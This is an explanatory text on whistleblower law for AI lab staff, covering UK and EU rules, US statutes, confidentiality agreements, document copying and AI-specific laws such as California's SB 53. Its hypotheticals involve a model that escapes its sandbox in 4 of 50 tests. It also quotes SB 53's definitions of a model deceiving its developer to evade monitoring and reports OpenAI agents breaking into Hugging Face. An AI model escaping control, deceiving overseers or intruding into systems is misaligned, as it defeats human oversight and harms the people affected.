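British whistleblower law is based on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The act is important for Google DeepMind staff in London because American courts have held that Sarbanes-Oxley protection does not cover employees working abroad. To qualify, a disclosure must contain information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show one of the problems listed in the act, including crimes, breaches of legal duties, danger to anyone's health or safety, and attempts to conceal any of these.

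The law then requires more of workers who make disclosures outside the employer. A worker who tells the employer needs little more than the reasonable belief. To tell a regulator on an official list, they must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that regulator's field. To tell the press or anyone else, they must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. They must also meet one of three conditions: they have already raised the matter with the employer or a listed regulator, they reasonably fear retaliation for doing so, or they reasonably expect the employer to destroy the evidence and no listed regulator covers the matter. The law waives this last requirement for an "exceptionally serious" failure, though the choice of recipient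 must still be reasonable.

### *Guja* and *Halet*

The European Court of Human Rights treats whistleblowing as a form of free expression. Iacob Guja ran the press office of Moldova's Prosecutor General. He gave a newspaper two letters suggesting that politicians had interfered in criminal cases, and his employer dismissed him. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008) the court ruled in his favour and set out six criteria:

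1. whether he had another effective channel;
2. how much the public interest in the information weighed;
3. whether the information was authentic;
4. how much damage the disclosure did;
5. whether he acted in good faith;
6. how severe the punishment was.

The court weighs these together, so serious wrongdoing can justify more damage to the employer.

*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) extended this approach to lawful conduct at a private company. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC, gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly multinational companies' tax returns. They added to the LuxLeaks reporting on tax arrangements that Luxembourg had approved. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The Grand Chamber held by twelve votes to five that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It accepted that the public can have an interest in practices that are legal but reprehensible, and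 even in information that contributes to a serious debate about whether a practice is harmful. Courts must weigh that interest against the harm to clients and others as well as to the employer.

This comes closest to the situation of an AI researcher who thinks a legal practice is too dangerous, but it protects employees less reliably than a statute. As with *Bărbulescu*, the judgments apply to private employers only through national courts, and an employee can rarely predict how a court will weigh six factors. The damage criterion would also count heavily against disclosing the appendix.

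| Law | Inside the company | Government body | Press or outside organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | Yes, federal agencies and Congress | No, under *Tides* |
| Dodd-Frank | Only with a report to the SEC | Yes, the SEC | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Section 7 | Yes, on shared working conditions | Yes, on the same subjects | Yes, on the same subjects, unless disloyal |
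| Whistleblower Protection Act (federal staff) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a statute or executive order requires secrecy |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes | If reporting failed or would be futile, or in serious danger |
| UK law | Yes | Yes, a listed regulator | If reasonable and the extra conditions hold |

### A lawful but dangerous practice

Suppose the lab lets the model that escaped its sandbox in 4 of 50 attempts write code for the company's own servers. No rule forbids this, and the researcher reports it to a government agency. The agency is a proper recipient and the researcher's belief may well be reasonable, but section 1102.5 does not protect the report because it discloses no violation. Sarbanes-Oxley can protect the researcher only if the lab is publicly listed and told investors something different. Newer statutes written for AI companies fill part of this gap.

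The researcher would have a better chance in New York. An escape rate of 8% in a named test is specific, but the lab would argue that the danger to the public is not substantial because the model never left its test machines.

British law protects disclosures about danger to health or safety, but only if someone has already been put in danger or is "likely" to be, and tribunals have generally read "likely" as more probable than not. A researcher who believes that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster might fail this test, even though most people would want to know about such a risk. The researcher would do better to argue that the lab is already endangering people by exposing them to that risk.

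### A report to an outside safety organisation

Suppose the researcher sends the body of the report to a charity that studies AI accidents. The main American statutes do not protect this disclosure, because the charity is neither a regulator nor part of the company. The choice is sensible in other ways, since the charity's staff can understand the result and are less likely than a newspaper to publish it. The charity might pass the information to the SEC, but after *Tides* the researcher cannot count on that possibility for protection. Having a lawyer file the report with the SEC is different, because the SEC's rules expressly allow anonymous reports through a lawyer.

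If the lab had hired the charity to evaluate the model and authorised staff to share such results, the report would not have been a leak. The researcher would have needed whistleblower law only if the lab later punished them for the report.

The EU directive's preamble mentions civil society organisations alongside the media as possible recipients of a public disclosure, so telling the charity would have to meet the conditions for public disclosure. British law requires the recipient to be a reasonable choice, and a discreet group of specialists should meet that test more easily than a popular social media account. In the United States, the researcher has less protection for telling the charity than for telling a federal agency, even if the agency has no AI experts. They could ask the charity general questions without revealing anything confidential, then send the document to the agency.

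### An anonymous tip after a regulator ignored a report

In this case the researcher reports a suspected legal violation to a regulator on 1 March and receives only an acknowledgement. On 1 October the researcher sends a reporter an anonymous message.

Under the EU directive, the researcher is probably protected if the breach falls within a listed field. Seven months exceeds even the longer time limit. Someone who goes public anonymously keeps the protection if the company later identifies them. A tip on 1 April would have been too early unless another condition applied. The researcher's claim would also be weaker if the regulator had investigated and closed the case with reasons, because an authority can take appropriate action without reaching the conclusion the whistleblower wanted. A British tribunal would consider the earlier report and the regulator's response when deciding whether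 the tip was reasonable.

At a private American lab, the regulator's silence changes very little. The report of 1 March is still protected if it met the statute's conditions, but that protection does not extend to the tip. The lab may punish the researcher for the tip but not for the report, so a dispute would depend on which of the two led to the dismissal. Anonymity makes the researcher harder to identify but gives them no extra rights. It could also complicate a later claim, because under Sarbanes-Oxley an employee must show that the employer knew or suspected that they had made the protected report.

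MacLean was in a similar position, and he won because he worked for the government. When the regulator fails to act, the lab researcher's only legally recognised next step is to try another official body or Congress.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on the initial training of models, resigned from Anthropic and announced it in seven posts on X. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Many news outlets called him a whistleblower.

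Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to superintelligence and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models may be necessary, according to the blog article *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The quoted posts mention no failed test, broken rule or concealed incident. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon claimed the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. The next day he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared it would cut corners in future.

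The nearest thing to inside information was Coxon's claim that executives sound sensible in the press and "express fear privately". The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) thought this part valuable, arguing in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon was well placed to describe what people at the two companies were thinking, but that some of his other statements were speculation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger's agreement makes Coxon's account of his colleagues' fears more credible, but it isn't evidence that the fears are correct.

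The posts were therefore hardly a leak. They released opinions, and a company might plausibly call only the remark about executives confidential. They were not a protected disclosure under the main American statutes either, because Coxon identified no violation and addressed the general public. If he had accused Anthropic of hiding the danger from investors, the company could have pointed to the warning about existential risks in its registration statement. British law would not obviously help someone in his position. British courts require a disclosure to contain enough facts to show one of the listed problems, so "the wards have not been cleaned for two weeks" can qualify, but "you are ignoring health and safety" normally cannot.

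Coxon needed protection less than most, since he had already resigned. Mills reported that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Nothing in the accounts of his resignation suggests that Anthropic retaliated. According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

Coxon spoke at a New York City Council hearing on AI on 5 October (WGAU, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, 2026). Menin has also proposed giving whistleblowers a share of the penalties resulting from their reports (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear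 at New York City hearing*, 2026). The law protects disclosures to a council much better than posts on a social network. California protects testimony to a public body's inquiry, and New York counts an elected council as a public body. But a witness would still have to describe a violation or, in New York, a substantial and specific danger, and repeating a general warning under oath would not meet that requirement.

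Staff who agree with such a warning while still employed take a greater risk than Coxon did. The constitutional right to free speech does not restrain private employers, and section 7 is unlikely to cover a senior researcher's views on human extinction. California law forbids employers from controlling employees' political activities, and this might protect a researcher who publicly calls for a ban on more capable models. It would be less helpful to a researcher who only said that their employer was reckless.

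## Confidentiality agreements and taking documents: what employers cannot forbid

An AI researcher who makes a legally protected report has usually signed a confidentiality agreement that seems to forbid it. American courts generally will not enforce such an agreement against a report to the right authority, but they give employees much less freedom to copy documents that support the report.

### Three kinds of clause

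A confidentiality clause is the main part of an NDA. A non-disparagement clause forbids employees to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals nothing secret. A notice-before-reporting clause requires them to inform the company, or get its approval, before they contact an authority.

The researcher who copied the evaluation report could breach any one of these three clauses without breaching the others. Telling an agency that the model escaped in 4 of 50 attempts would breach the confidentiality clause. Writing online that the lab is careless, using only public facts, would breach the non-disparagement clause. The notice clause would apply even if the contract otherwise allowed the researcher to report to the agency. It may be the most harmful of the three, because managers would learn who was complaining before any official did.

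A lab can normally enforce a confidentiality clause against someone who talks to a competitor, but it may not be able to enforce one against someone who reports to a regulator. Courts refuse to enforce any contract term if public policy against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (Southern District of California, 2017) describes how a state court applied this rule in *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000). An investor had promised not to discuss a securities agent's misconduct with anyone, including regulators, in order to get money back from the agent. The investor later wrote to the agent's employer, which led to an industry investigation and sanctions, and the agent sued. The court refused to enforce the promise.

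The agent in that case had little to protect except the settlement. A lab's NDA protects real trade secrets, so its employees have a stronger legal position where a statute or regulation directly addresses the clause.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

The strongest such rule is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. It forbids "any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The rule makes an exception for certain information about the legal representation of a client.

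A company can break the rule through wording alone. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015 against KBR, an engineering contractor that had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could be dismissed for discussing their interviews without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had silenced, but KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, an account by the whistleblower's law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto.

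In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million for asking clients who received certain payments to sign agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not approach the SEC themselves. JD Supra's *SEC Fines Broker-Dealer* describes another case, in which a firm told staff to get approval from its legal or compliance department before contacting the SEC. The SEC fined the firm even though its parent company had a separate policy that allowed such contact. A lab that publishes a generous whistleblowing policy should therefore still correct its old contracts.

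Some company lawyers think the SEC has gone too far. Bishop calls Rule 21F-17(a) "outrageously broad" in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority*. The National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) notes that at least one federal court in New York has rejected a challenge to the rule.

The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made employees give up any SEC award for whistleblowing. But the rule only protects communication with the SEC about securities law, so it doesn't help a researcher whose contract forbids telling another agency about a dangerous but lawful practice.

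### Trade-secret immunity and California law

A 2016 federal law gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to an official at any level of government. Their only purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The provision, *Exceptions to prohibitions* (18 U.S.C. § 1833), also protects court filings made under seal and covers contractors and consultants. Employers must mention the immunity in their NDAs or in a policy the NDAs refer to. If they don't, they cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee they sue for trade secret theft.

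The researcher could therefore send even the appendix, with its instructions for the escapes, to an official in confidence if they suspected that the lab had broken a law. The immunity wouldn't cover sending it to a newspaper or a safety charity, or reporting a danger that no law forbids. It also doesn't excuse unlawful access to the material, and by itself it doesn't stop the lab from dismissing anyone.

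Whistleblower immunity does not always stop a trade secret lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company employee had taken boxes of documents from work and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts declined to dismiss the company's trade secret claim because the record did not yet show what was in the boxes or whether he planned to report a violation.

In California, section 1102.5 bans rules that prevent employees from reporting violations, and a separate law in force since 2022 restricts exit agreements. These agreements may not stop departing employees from disclosing workplace conduct that they reasonably believe is unlawful, and any non-disparagement clause must say so. The employer must also tell employees that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. The 2022 law is broader than the federal rules because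 it does not limit who may receive the information. Companies may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms of an agreement that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign. According to a passage from Piper quoted by Willison (2024), it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. For many employees, this equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

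Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and he said it was about 85% of his family's net worth. People who had signed could not explain their silence, so the terms came to light partly because he was willing to lose the money.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper then reported on company documents that carried Altman's signature and gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. His denial may be true, since executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely. But an employee deciding whether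 to sign could not have known that OpenAI would never use the power.

On 23 May OpenAI sent former employees a message saying it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release did not cover agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. A contributor to *OpenAI Fallout*, an online discussion, doubted that every former employee had received the message and pointed out that anyone still bound by the terms could not say so.

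Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees, six of them anonymous, published the "Right to Warn" letter on 4 June. They asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity. OpenAI had already conceded much of this but kept its confidentiality agreements. The signatories complained that broad agreements of this kind "block us from voicing our concerns".

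In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to waive whistleblower awards. If the allegations were accurate, the contracts had the same kinds of fault the SEC had already penalised at KBR and Monolith. The complainants did not need to show that OpenAI had ever taken anyone's equity. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

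The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty against OpenAI since. That is weak evidence about the merits, because the SEC rarely comments on investigations and often closes them without announcing it. OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns, and members of Congress have proposed laws that would make NDAs unenforceable against AI whistleblowers.

Sayidali and colleagues think the bills leave two contract problems unsolved. A company could still ask staff to sign an unenforceable NDA, whereas Rule 21F-17 makes it an offence just to impose one. The bills also don't state that taking back equity counts as retaliation. Even employees who keep their equity usually cannot sell it freely while the company is private. They depend on sales the company organises, so it can pressure former staff without taking back their equity.

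### Why courts hesitate over copied documents

A regulator that receives thousands of tips a year can more easily act on one that comes with documents. Copies also preserve evidence if managers destroy the originals. But a company cannot keep its documents confidential if anyone with a grievance may take them in bulk and look for a reason later. In a 2007 case about the technology company JDS Uniphase, a federal court ruled that employees may not "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of documents just because these might help them expose wrongdoing.

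Courts have mostly dealt with this by asking whether the employee acted reasonably. An influential version of the test comes from the Sixth Circuit's *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008). Kathleen Niswander, an insurance claims adjuster who worked from home, had joined a lawsuit accusing her employer of paying women less. When her lawyers asked for relevant documents, she found none about pay. She sent them other papers instead, including claim files with policyholders' personal details, because these would remind her of occasions when she believed her supervisor had retaliated against her. The company fired her, and the court upheld its decision after considering six factors:

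1. how she obtained the documents;
2. whom she gave them to;
3. what they contained, including how confidential they were and how relevant to her claim;
4. why she handed them over;
5. what the employer's privacy policy covered;
6. whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Niswander already had the files for her work and gave them only to lawyers, but this did not help her much because she had searched for evidence. The claim files also proved nothing by themselves, and she could have written notes instead.

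The court compared her with two other employees. One had searched his supervisor's desk on the night he was refused a promotion, copied a list ranking staff for layoffs and shown it to a colleague on the list. He lost his case. The other came across apparent evidence of age discrimination on a computer his company had given him and gave it to his lawyer. An appeals court let his retaliation claim go ahead.

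Two of the judges in *Niswander* disagreed about the last factor. One thought that an employee who can preserve evidence without breaking the rules must always do so. The other thought it might still be reasonable to take confidential papers to a lawyer for advice. The disagreement matters for AI staff because a researcher can nearly always write down a report's title and date instead of taking the report.

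### Quinlan and the 1,800 pages

Joyce Quinlan was the executive director of human resources at the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright when it promoted a less experienced man over her. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (2010), she copied more than 1,800 pages from files she had access to through her job and gave them to her lawyers. Some of the pages contained colleagues' salaries and Social Security numbers. The company fired her after her lawyers used one of the documents, an appraisal of her new boss's performance, to question a witness.

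The court's seven factors resemble those in *Niswander*, but it also asked whether the employee had a good reason to copy a document instead of describing it, how far the disclosure disrupted the business, and how the ruling would affect the aims of the discrimination law. Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim for Employee* explains that the court protected the lawyers' use of the appraisal in questioning, but not Quinlan's copying of it. Curtiss-Wright could therefore have fired her for taking the document, but the court accepted that it had fired her over the questioning and upheld a verdict of about ten million dollars, according to Seyfarth.

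This distinction is hard to use in practice because an employer often learns of the copying only when a lawyer produces the copy. It also doesn't protect employees from prosecution. In 2015 the same court let criminal charges proceed against Saavedra, a school board employee who had taken documents for a lawsuit, according to HRMA-NJ's *New Jersey Supreme Court's Saavedra Decision Serves as Warning to Employees* (2015).

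### Erhart and the bank's files

Charles Erhart's dispute with BofI Federal Bank is the closest guide for AI labs, because it involved a California whistleblower with a broad NDA. Erhart, an internal auditor, suspected that the bank was withholding information from regulators. In early 2015 he contacted the SEC and the bank's main regulator. He also emailed files to his personal account, copied others to a USB drive, opened some on his girlfriend's computer and sent his mother a spreadsheet of customers' Social Security numbers for safekeeping. He sued the bank for retaliation, and it countersued.

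In 2017 the Southern District of California ruled that the bank could not enforce the NDA against Erhart's reports to the regulators, but could enforce it against any disclosures to the press that it proved he had made. Erhart had to show that taking the copied files was "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations, a question the court left to a jury. Even the e-mail to his mother might be protected if he had reasonably feared that the bank would destroy the information.

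The court took the phrase "reasonably necessary" from *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), in which a departing employee had copied almost 11 gigabytes of data after reading only the file names. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said there was "some merit" in an exception to NDAs for whistleblowers who take documents, but it didn't decide whether to adopt one because no sensible exception would have covered her. Erhart said he had chosen each document because it related to a specific allegation, and the lists of files seemed largely to support this.

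A jury awarded Erhart $1.5 million and rejected all six of the bank's counterclaims, according to Jury Verdict Alert's *Whistleblower sues bank employer*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), but the appeal was not about the copying and the decision sets no precedent. In July 2025 the bank asked the US Supreme Court to overturn it, according to Konnath's *Axos Wants Justices To Undo Auditor's $1.5M Retaliation Win* (2025).

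The bank's chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, also sued Erhart personally for taking his tax and account records. A jury awarded Garrabrants only $1,502, but the trial judge then ordered Erhart to pay more than $1.3 million towards his legal fees. In *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2023), the California Court of Appeal reversed the whole judgment and sent the case back. Among other errors, the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that Erhart needed to have believed the records would otherwise be lost or destroyed. Ten years after he first contacted the SEC, Erhart had mostly won, but he had faced a bill nearly as large as his own award for more than a year.

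### Three pages and a whole folder

Suppose an evaluator at a California lab keeps three pages about a suppressed safety test and gives them to a lawyer. The first records 4 escapes in 50 attempts. The second is an email in which a manager orders the team to delete that result. The third, from the final report, states that no model escaped, which the lab has also told investors. An engineer on the project, worried about the same test, downloads the entire project folder to a private cloud account.

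| | Evaluator | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| How obtained | Received the pages for work | Had access, but used only part of the folder for work |
| Relevance | All three pages | 12 of 6,000 files |
| Confidential contents | Results and one e-mail | Code, training methods, escape instructions, colleagues' personal data |
| Recipient | A lawyer | Nobody yet, though an outside company stores the files |
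| Reason for copying | A manager has already ordered a deletion | Something in the folder might be useful |
| Alternative | Notes, which could not prove what the deleted page contained | Copying the 12 files |

The evaluator has a strong case. The statement to investors suggests a possible securities violation, so the trade-secret immunity should cover giving the pages to the lawyer in order to report it. The manager's order is a good reason to keep a copy rather than just a note of the title. The lab's best reply would be that its servers hold backups, which a regulator could demand. A judge who thought employees must always use an available alternative might accept that argument if the evaluator knew about the backups. Under the approach in *Quinlan*, the lab might also be free to dismiss the evaluator for keeping the pages, but not for what the lawyer did with them.

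Keeping the same three pages would be much riskier if the lab had told investors nothing about escapes and had broken no other law, because the immunity and the exception in *Erhart* both depend largely on a suspected violation.

The engineer would probably lose the argument over the folder. Only 0.2% of the files concern the test, and downloading everything without sorting it closely resembles the copying in *Cafasso*. The trade-secret immunity covers confidential disclosure to an official or a lawyer, not storage in a private cloud account. The engineer could say that there was no time to choose, which would be more convincing if the lab was about to cut off their access and they deleted the other 5,988 files that evening. The volume counts against the engineer mainly because almost none of the material relates to the complaint. The number of pages is not decisive, since Quinlan copied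 1,800 and Erhart took home about 500 on paper alone.

The engineer can still report the test. A court could protect a message to the SEC about the 12 files and, in the same case, make the engineer pay for taking the rest. The engineer would do best to contact a lawyer immediately, without opening or forwarding anything else. The lawyer can then arrange with the lab how to return the folder and preserve the relevant files.

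## Laws written for AI employees and their channels to regulators

California's general whistleblower law did not protect the researcher who told a government agency that a lab was letting an escape-prone model write code for its own servers, because no rule forbade the practice. Since 2025 legislators have tried to close this gap in two ways. Some laws and bills protect reports of danger even if nobody has broken a law. Others place new duties on AI companies, so that more kinds of dangerous conduct become violations that employees can report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does both.

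### Who can report under SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which it defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Outsiders often cannot tell which companies have passed the computing threshold. In January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed it, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The list has very probably grown since.

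Any employee can report a violation of SB 53, because section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protects reports about breaches of state law. Only a "covered employee" can also report a danger that breaks no law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

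- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk, which the law defines separately, causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

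A researcher who tests whether models can escape their sandboxes is clearly a covered employee, but the status of many other employees is uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading would include everyone in information security, since they address the risk of stolen weights, while a narrow reading would include only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer who maintains the sandbox servers and finds that nobody reads the servers' alerts may not know which reading applies until a court decides.

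SB 53 does not protect contractors. A California Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists their removal among the amendments to the bill. The omission is significant because labs often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A contractor who has worked full-time for one lab for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

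### More than 50 people or $1 billion

A covered employee who reports a danger must have reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial and that it results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

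- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's law does not require the disaster to be more likely than not, so a 5% chance of catastrophe could well count as a material risk there, though it might fail the British test. But a single incident must threaten more than 50 people. A cyberattack directed by a human does not count, whatever its scale. The Institute for Law & AI calls the casualty threshold unprecedented and notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

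In the constructed case, a model that escapes its sandbox in 4 of 50 attempts has evaded its developer's control. The researcher would still need to explain how an escape could hurt more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. The explanation would be fairly convincing if the model had also broken into a simulated hospital network in another test. The researcher might struggle if the model had escaped and then done nothing, although any competent safety engineer would want the escape investigated. The researcher has to make this judgement before reporting, without knowing whether a court will later find it reasonable, and the Institute expects that uncertainty to discourage reports.

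### Reporting a broken promise instead

An employee will often be safer reporting a violation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

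Suppose a lab promises in its framework that a model that has escaped a sandbox will not work on the company's servers. Letting such a model write code for those servers would violate SB 53, and any employee could report it. If the framework doesn't address this, only a covered employee who can meet the catastrophic-risk threshold is protected. A lab can therefore reduce what its staff may safely report by making vaguer promises.

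The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). An employee who complained that OpenAI had failed to file a required report would have been wrong, though the complaint might still have been protected if the mistake was reasonable. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it that August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

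### Who can receive a report

Under SB 53, covered employees can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. They can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The law does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that members of Congress may not qualify. The law also does not explicitly protect employees who tell the press or the public, even when the danger is imminent.

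The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. An employee who believes the law has been broken can still write to the office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency. An employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law is safer going to the Attorney General.

SB 53 has two advantages over the general law. It lacks the trade secret exception in section 1102.5, so a covered employee has a better argument for giving technical details to the Attorney General. It also bars a frontier developer from even making a contract that prevents a protected report, much as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does for securities law.

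It is less clear what the Attorney General would do with a report of a danger that breaks no law. The office may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or other agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The report is exempt from public records requests. But the Institute notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases. It also criticises the lack of confidentiality rules for reports to the state. The hotline is a partial exception, because the law that created it requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

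### The anonymous process and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. This could help a warning reach the company's leaders even if a manager wants to suppress it.

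Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly supported worry has used the channel correctly, yet may have no claim under the law if the company identifies and punishes them. The law does not explicitly forbid the company to try to identify them. Restricting the channel to covered employees would make this easier. If only 40 of a lab's 5,000 staff may use it, the company knows that any report came from one of those 40.

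An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, and the burden of proof favours the employee. They can also ask for an injunction early in the case, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the law. The judge must consider whether the lab's conduct would deter other covered employees from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. A researcher whose work visa or unvested shares depend on the job might benefit more from court-ordered reinstatement within weeks than from damages several years later.

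The fines for retaliation are small. The state can impose up to $10,000 for each act, which is 0.002% of the minimum revenue for a company to count as large. The maximum fine for breaching SB 53's publication and reporting duties is $1 million.

No employee appears to have publicly relied on SB 53's whistleblower rules in 2026. Because reports are confidential, the lack of public cases is weak evidence of how often people use the rules. From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. A low figure could mean that staff saw few dangers or that they did not trust the channel.

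### New York and Illinois

The bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally included whistleblower protections, but legislators removed them in an early amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk lists the lack of whistleblower protections among the act's main differences from SB 53.

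The omission matters less than it would in California because New York's general law already protects reports of dangers that break no law, and it covers former employees and individual contractors. The RAISE Act will also create new violations that staff can report under that law. For example, it requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, so an employee who learns that a lab has missed the deadline could tell a public body.

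In 2026 Illinois passed a law closer to California's. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 already requires the same things, although the firm presents them as an advance on California. The Illinois law is weaker in one respect. It bars private lawsuits and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, as another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, points out. A dismissed employee would probably have to sue under Illinois's general whistleblower law.

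### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators, led by Charles Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792 in the Senate, H.R. 3460 in the House) on 15 May 2025. The Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions. It was still a bill in July 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

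The bill would protect all current and former employees and independent contractors, while SB 53 protects only employees responsible for safety. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without showing that more than 50 people might be hurt. The permitted recipients include supervisors, regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General and any member of Congress. A successful claimant could get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation. The company could not use an NDA or an arbitration agreement to take these rights away.

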